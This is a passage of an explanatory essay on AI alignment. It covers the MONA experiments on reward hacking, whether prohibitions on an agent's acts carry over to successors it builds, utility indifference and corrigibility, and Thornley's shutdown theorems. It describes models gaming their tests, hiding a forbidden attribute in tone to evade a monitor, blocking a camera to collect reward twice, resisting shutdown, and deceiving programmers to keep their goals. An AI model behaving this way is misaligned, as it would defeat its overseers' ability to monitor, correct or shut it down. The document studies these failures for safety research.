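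With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its programs then passed easily and earned high rewards, but did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model earned less reward during training but wrote programs that did better on the separate tests. The experimenters repeated each kind of training ten times.

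In another setting, the model had to rewrite a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's finances did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. Both kinds of training taught the model to avoid the monitor's penalties, which averaged below 0.002 out of 1.

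The model with ordinary training nevertheless scored higher than was possible without using nationality. It had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone. Given two applications that differed only in nationality, it described the English applicant's finances more doubtfully than the Welsh applicant's, and then rejected the English applicant. When the experimenters swapped the nationalities in the data, its score fell sharply. The swap made no difference to the model trained with MONA, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

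This experiment suggests why banning an act can fail. The monitor penalised mentions of nationality, and the model avoided them but still passed the information on. The monitor may have had less effect than it seems, though, because in one run the experimenters accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality and the model still hid the information in its tone. They think the model was disinclined to mention nationality even before training.

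The third setting, called Camera Dropbox, is close to the cleaning example. An agent on a small grid should push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the round when it sees a box go in. If the agent blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push in both boxes and collect the reward twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the results for neural networks from the original researchers' released data:

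| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

In a simpler version without neural networks, Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent could look. With accurate approval, looking one step ahead was enough to do the task properly, and agents that looked further ahead began to block the camera. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task. Even with large errors, they could find a number of steps that let the agent do the task without leading it to block the camera.

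### Where the approval comes from

MONA works only if approval does not depend on what actually happens after the action. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave each rewritten application to a frozen copy of the model. They based approval on whether the copy made the right decision. The model again learned to hide nationality in the application's tone, because the frozen copy picked up the hint and its success counted as approval. Similarly, if the owner of the room judged the cloth by letting a simulated robot finish the job and reading its sensor, he would approve of the cloth.

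The researchers describe several ways for the overseer to set the approval. The safest and most restrictive is to ask whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task themselves. A less restrictive option, which the researchers expect will often be best, is to predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues the task. The least restrictive is to wait for the final result and base the approval on it, which turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

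The ideal approval in Camera Dropbox came from a calculation that already included the correct way to do the task. Heath replaced it with simple statistical models trained to recognise good and bad behaviour from examples. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

This result is hard to interpret because Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most of the settings only once. An agent that seldom pushes a box into the hole has little chance to push in a second. With longer training, it might have learned the task or learned to block the camera.

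## Would the prohibition last, and what does each option cost?

The designs in the last section limit the agent that its designers originally built. Premise 4 also requires the limit to survive when the agent rewrites itself or builds a successor. Whether the limit survives depends largely on whose behaviour it covers.

### A ban on the agent's own acts

Suppose the cleaning robot from the last section must never cover its dirt sensor. Sweeping is worth 0.7 to it. Covering the sensor would be worth 0.9, but the rule removes that action from its list. The robot can also build a small drone that has no such rule, for a penalty of 0.05. If the drone covers the sensor with no further penalty, the robot gets 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85, which is more than it gets from sweeping. The rule doesn't forbid building a drone, so the robot builds one.

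The rule forbids only covering the sensor, so the robot could also delete it and would score higher without it. Current-goal evaluation would not stop this, because it protects only the robot's goals, and the rule limits how the robot may pursue them.

The designers could add that the robot must not delete the rule or build anything that lacks it. If the drone has the same rule, including the part about building, anything it builds will have the rule too, so the ban tiles. But the robot might still pay a neighbour to hang a coat on the sensor, or leave the drone's parts where a child will assemble them. To prevent this, the rule must also cover what the robot brings about through others, which requires the robot to forecast what they will do.

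Alternatively, the designers could give the robot the goal that nobody covers a sensor. It would then build only drones that leave sensors alone, because it would count a drone's tampering as a bad result. But it would treat the ban as one more outcome to trade off, so it would also cover one sensor itself to stop two drones from covering two others.

### The puzzle about minimising violations

The same choice arises in human morality, in a puzzle that philosophers associate with Robert Nozick and Samuel Scheffler. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* defines a constraint as a rule that forbids you to act in some way regardless of the consequences. In its example, the Mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. If killing is so bad, it seems odd to forbid the one killing that would prevent five. Yet many people find it heinous to permit that killing.

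Some consequentialists try to explain constraints by counting the act itself as part of its outcome, so that "I killed someone" makes an outcome worse. This is not enough, as a case from the philosopher Mark Schroeder shows. Hans, Franz and Jens can each kill someone to stop the other two from killing. Write $H$ for the outcome in which only Hans kills, $H\&F$ for the one in which Hans and Franz both do, and so on, with $>$ for "is better than". A single ranking that forbids both Hans and Jens to kill has to include

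$$J\&F > H > H\&F > J > J\&F$$

The ranking must include $J\&F>H$ to forbid Hans to kill, and $H\&F>J$ to forbid Jens to kill. Adding a killing makes an outcome worse, so $J>J\&F$ and $H>H\&F$. Together these give $J>J\&F>H>H\&F>J$, so $J$ would have to be better than itself.

The usual solution gives each person a separate ranking, so that Hans's killing is especially bad relative to Hans. Critics object that this gives up the appealing idea that you may always do what is best. The paper proposes to keep one ranking but distinguish the outcome "I myself kill" from "Hans kills", even when Hans is the one thinking. Only Hans can think of himself in that first-person way, so his "I myself kill" appears only among the outcomes of his own choice. If every such first-person outcome ranks below two killings by other people, none of the three may kill, and the contradiction disappears. The paper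 treats the justification for this ranking as a separate question.

These solutions do not help much with successors. Hans's special reason not to kill applies only to his own killings. If he builds a machine that kills, the killings are not his, so he has only the ordinary reason to prevent them. If he instead counts the machine as part of himself and aims to minimize his own killings, he should kill one person today to stop the machine from killing two tomorrow.

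### Byrnes and his critics

The same difficulty came up in a 2025 exchange about what very capable AIs will want. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes uses "consequentialist preferences" to mean preferences about the state of the world after a course of action is over, especially long after. He expects a superintelligent AI to have some of these, because wanting a result is the best way to achieve ambitious things, but he thinks it could have other preferences too. For example, someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend cares about how she treats her friend now, and may put all her intelligence into it.

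Byrnes considers three reasons to expect that an AI with such mixed preferences would give way to a pure consequentialist:

- Pure consequentialists might outcompete it. Byrnes mainly expects a single AI to take control and block all rivals, and he thinks an AI with mixed preferences could do that.
- Its preferences about the future might squash the others as it reflects. He thinks this is probably wrong or overstated, because an AI optimises only what it wants to optimise.
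- Training might select for the pure pursuit of reward. He finds this worrying for the usual kinds of reward function, and hopes that a less familiar kind, which he thinks the human brain uses, would avoid it.

One reader applied the argument about reflection to successors. An AI that objects to committing murder itself will not necessarily build a successor with the same objection, whereas an AI that wants more people alive will build one that wants this too. The reader compared the objection to disgust at picking up insects. You might not want to lose your disgust, but still get someone else to pick up the insects.

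Another reader replied that integrity is different from disgust. An AI with real integrity, they said, would try to build an honest successor if instructed to, or at least admit that it wouldn't. The critic agreed that these extra assumptions would be enough, but said nobody knows how to build integrity that survives as a system becomes more intelligent.

Byrnes suggested, as a toy example, an AI that wants the world to keep a certain property continuously. If an AI only wants its owner to end up with power, it might imprison him somewhere safe, gather power for itself and hand it over later. If it wants him to have power at every moment, that plan fails. Because the preference doesn't refer to the AI, it works for successors too, which is an advantage over a rule about the AI's own acts. But the AI would again be minimising violations, so it might take power from its owner for an hour to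 stop someone else from taking it for a year.

### Is consequentialism incomplete?

People have mixed preferences like those Byrnes describes. A LessWrong post, *An argument that consequentialism is incomplete*, says that thinking about results suits some wishes, such as making money, but that play is mostly about the process. Someone who respects other people's wishes may know what he is unwilling to do without knowing what end result he wants. And someone who wants to climb a mountain won't be satisfied with being put at the top, or with being given the feeling of having climbed it.

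One objection is that people with such wishes can end up repeating the same activity over and over. The post's example comes from the fiction of Greg Egan, in which a man carves table legs for thousands of hours and erases his memory of each one so that the next is still a pleasure. The post answers that goals about results also look strange at the extreme, since someone who maximises happiness may end up filling vats with happy goo.

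Several readers replied that "I climbed the mountain myself" is also a consequence, and that a consequentialist can want it. The post's author answered that if any true statement can count as a consequence, every rule is about consequences and the word "consequentialist" means nothing.

A utility function scores whole courses of events, so it can give a climb a higher score than a helicopter ride to the same summit. The argument therefore counts against agents that care only about end states, not against every agent that chooses by predicted results. But it does show that we can infer very little about what an agent will do from knowing only that it is a consequentialist in this wide sense.

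The wide sense also suggests that a prohibition is better placed in the utility function. If the cleaning robot's utility function gives a low score to every course of events in which it covers the sensor, the robot has a reason not to delete the rule, because it foresees that its later self would cover the sensor. The drone remains a problem because the low score applies only to what the robot does itself, just as someone who wants to climb a mountain himself has no reason to build a robot that wants to climb it. And if the low score is finite, a big enough prize outweighs it.

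### Does an indifferent agent stay indifferent?

Researchers have studied these problems most closely in work on off switches. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, the aim is an AI that doesn't want to cause or prevent the switch being pressed, but does want the switch to keep working, even if the AI can modify itself.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, looked for a utility function that would achieve this. They rejected simply adding penalties for deceiving the programmers, blocking the shutdown button or building agents without one. The agent would still gain by preventing its programmers from correcting it, so it would search for a method the penalties didn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare such penalties to a refrigerating element added to a toaster that burns bread.

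A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't work either. If it is too low, the agent will pay to stop anyone from pressing the button, and if it is too high, the agent may behave alarmingly so that someone does. Soares and colleagues therefore compensated the agent, in a variation on Armstrong's method from the last section. Let $U_N$ be the utility of normal work and $U_S$ a utility that rewards shutting down. If someone presses the button, the agent gets $U_S$ plus the correction

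$$f(a)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid \text{no press};\,a]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid \text{press};\,a]$$

where $a$ is what the agent did beforehand. For any given $a$, the agent now expects the same total whether or not someone presses the button.

In the example, the agent has to write software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose making the machines halt when someone presses the button takes a little extra effort, which lowers the value of normal work from 100 to 99. When someone presses it, $U_S$ is 50 if the machines halt safely and −1,000 if they don't.

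| Software | Total if nobody presses | Total if someone presses |
|---|---|---|
| Machines halt | 99 | 50 + (99 − 50) = 99 |
| Machines keep going | 100 | −1,000 + (100 + 1,000) = 100 |

The correction cancels out the whole loss of 1,000, so the agent leaves out the halting code to gain 1. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain is and however bad the result would be by $U_S$. The agent has no incentive to lose its own shutdown behaviour, but it won't give up any utility to pass that behaviour on. In this respect it resembles the satisficer in the first section, which might build a maximiser.

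Their agent also has a reason to press its own button in some cases. It values every plan by what it expects if the button stays unpressed. Suppose it will get 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The agent values simply watching the toss at 5. But if it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so it values building the arm at 10.

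*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a cruder version of indifference, in which the reward for shutting down equals the reward the agent expects once it has reached the button. Such an agent may still avoid the button, or turn itself into an agent without one. If avoiding the button would leave it slightly worse off, the agent lets people shut it down, so its obedience depends on small details of the situation.

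Soares and colleagues say that Armstrong's own version of indifference avoids the failure on the building site, but leads the agent to take bad gambles because it acts as if it had false beliefs. They also considered requiring the agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour no matter what it had to give up. The agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down. There must be some limit to what the agent gives up to keep the rule, but they did not know how to set it.

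*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) claims that its design does pass the behaviour on. The agent has an incentive to protect the reward function that contains the shutdown rule, so its successors inherit the rule. The claim depends on three formal conditions, some physical measures taken when building the agent, and surroundings that do not work against the agent's attempts to avoid a penalty. If the claim is right, the prohibition lasts because the agent protects it as other agents protect their goals.

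### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems about a wider class of agents, which need not maximise expected utility. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will press its shutdown button, and it can interfere to lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. The first theorem implies that the agent will lower the chance if it prefers to keep running and raise it if it prefers to shut down.

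The theorem's conditions are mostly modest. The agent must think at least one step ahead and favor higher odds of outcomes it prefers. Its preferences must be transitive and must not depend on which other options are available. It must be indifferent to shifting probability between outcomes it values equally, and have no intrinsic preference about whether it has interfered with the button.

This theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about shutting down, but the second theorem suggests that useful agents will rarely lack such preferences. Suppose an agent discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent regards a short run with three facts as exactly as good as a long run with four, it must prefer a short run with four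 facts to that long run. So it can be indifferent in at most six of the pairs, and must have a preference in at least 30. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

The third theorem shows that more patient agents will give up more to control the button. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. If it expects to shut down tomorrow before it can discover anything, it will give up today's 50 facts to delay the shutdown and get the 101. Patience also helps make an agent useful, so designers cannot easily do without it.

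A prohibition would break the condition that the agent doesn't mind interfering with the button. Thornley doubts that training can instil a reliable aversion to interference, because the aversion might be too narrow or too weak. Training might teach the agent not to block the button but leave it willing to build a decoy, mislead its owners or make copies of itself that ignore the button. Even a general aversion might give way when the agent found an unusually good opportunity. Designers who train an agent not to tamper with its reward would probably face the same two problems, since tampering also takes many forms.

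Thornley was exploring agents that violate completeness instead. Such an agent might have no preference between a short run with three facts and a long run with either three or four, just as a person torn between two careers may stay torn after one of them offers slightly better pay. But Thornley's definition of an agent that people can shut down does not extend to the agent's successors, as Soares and colleagues' definition of corrigibility does, so a solution to Thornley's problem could still fail to tile.

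Losing a prohibition is also easier than getting it back. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* points out that an agent revising its values stops when it no longer wants to change them, whether or not the result is good. An agent trying to reconcile two values can make the task much easier by dropping one, and it seldom regains a value it has dropped.

### What each option costs

An agent could weigh everything without restriction, use current-goal evaluation or obey a prohibition. Each option has its own price:

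| Option | What is lost | When it fails | Does it tile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted weighing | The original ends, if a changed measure gives a higher score | When the agent can change its measure cheaply | No. The agent will build any successor that promises a higher score |
| Current-goal evaluation | The chance to correct a wrong goal | When the goal is about the agent's record of the world, or the agent cannot foresee what a change will do | The goal does, if nobody rewards the agent for changing it. The way of choosing may not |
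| A prohibition | Good results that need the forbidden act | When the ban misses a route, or a large prize outweighs it | Only if it covers successors, or the agent values what it protects |

Current-goal evaluation is mainly a problem for the designers. Soares and colleagues note that even if an agent learns that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, it may still have a reason to deceive them so that they don't change its current one. The agent's way of choosing may also not persist through self-modification, because the agent may serve the same goal better by deciding differently, like the causal agents that rewrite themselves for Newcomb's predictor.

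Like Kaufman's advice to keep the vaccine study out of the newspapers, a prohibition gives up some good results to avoid bad ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on numbers that designers seldom know, but a simple case shows which numbers matter.

### Repairing a scale or tampering with it

A machine at a mill has enough flour each day to fill 100 sacks. Every night its scale drifts, so that by morning it shows only four-fifths of the true weight. The machine fills each sack until the scale shows a full load, so each sack gets a quarter too much flour, and the flour runs out after 80 sacks. A quarter-turn of a screw raises the readings by a quarter, which corrects the scale and lets the machine fill all 100 sacks.

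A second quarter-turn in the same direction makes the scale read a quarter too high. The machine then stops filling each sack at four-fifths of a load, and the scale passes 125 sacks as full, although none is. The two turns are physically the same act, so a ban on touching the screw prevents both and leaves the mill with 80 sacks a day.

Suppose that, without the ban, the machine tampers on a fraction $p$ of days, and that the mill's real output on those days is $x$. The ban pays when

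$$100(1-p)+px<80,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{20}{100-x}$$

| Real output on a day with tampering | The ban pays if the machine tampers on more than |
|---|---|
| 80 | No share of days is high enough |
| 50 | 40% of days |
| 0 | 20% of days |
| −100 | 10% of days |
| −1,900 | 1% of days |

Output below zero means that tampering wastes the day's flour and also does damage. For example, the mill might have to compensate its customers.

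The machine's goal largely determines $p$. If its goal is to have the scale pass as many sacks as possible, it will tamper every day, and the ban saves the mill 80 full sacks a day. If its goal is to produce full sacks and it understands the scale, it will never tamper, and the ban wastes 20 a day. When the owner can't tell which goal the machine has, and tampering leaves no full sacks, he should impose the ban if he thinks there is more than a 20% chance that it has the first goal.

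The answer also depends heavily on other details. If the scale drifts on only one night in ten, the mill loses an average of two sacks a day to the ban, so the ban is worthwhile if tampering would otherwise ruin more than 2% of days. If tampering is permanent and nobody notices, the ban is worthwhile over 1,000 days if the machine has more than about a 1 in 2,150 chance each day of tampering for the first time. But if the machine finds a way round the ban on 10% of days, and those days produce no full sacks, the mill averages only 72 sacks a day with the ban, which is then worthwhile only if the machine would otherwise tamper on more than 28% of days.

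The owner could also replace the ban with a narrower rule. He could buy a brass test weight and let the machine turn the screw only when the scale misreads the weight. The machine could then repair the scale every morning and fill 100 sacks, as long as it couldn't file down the brass.
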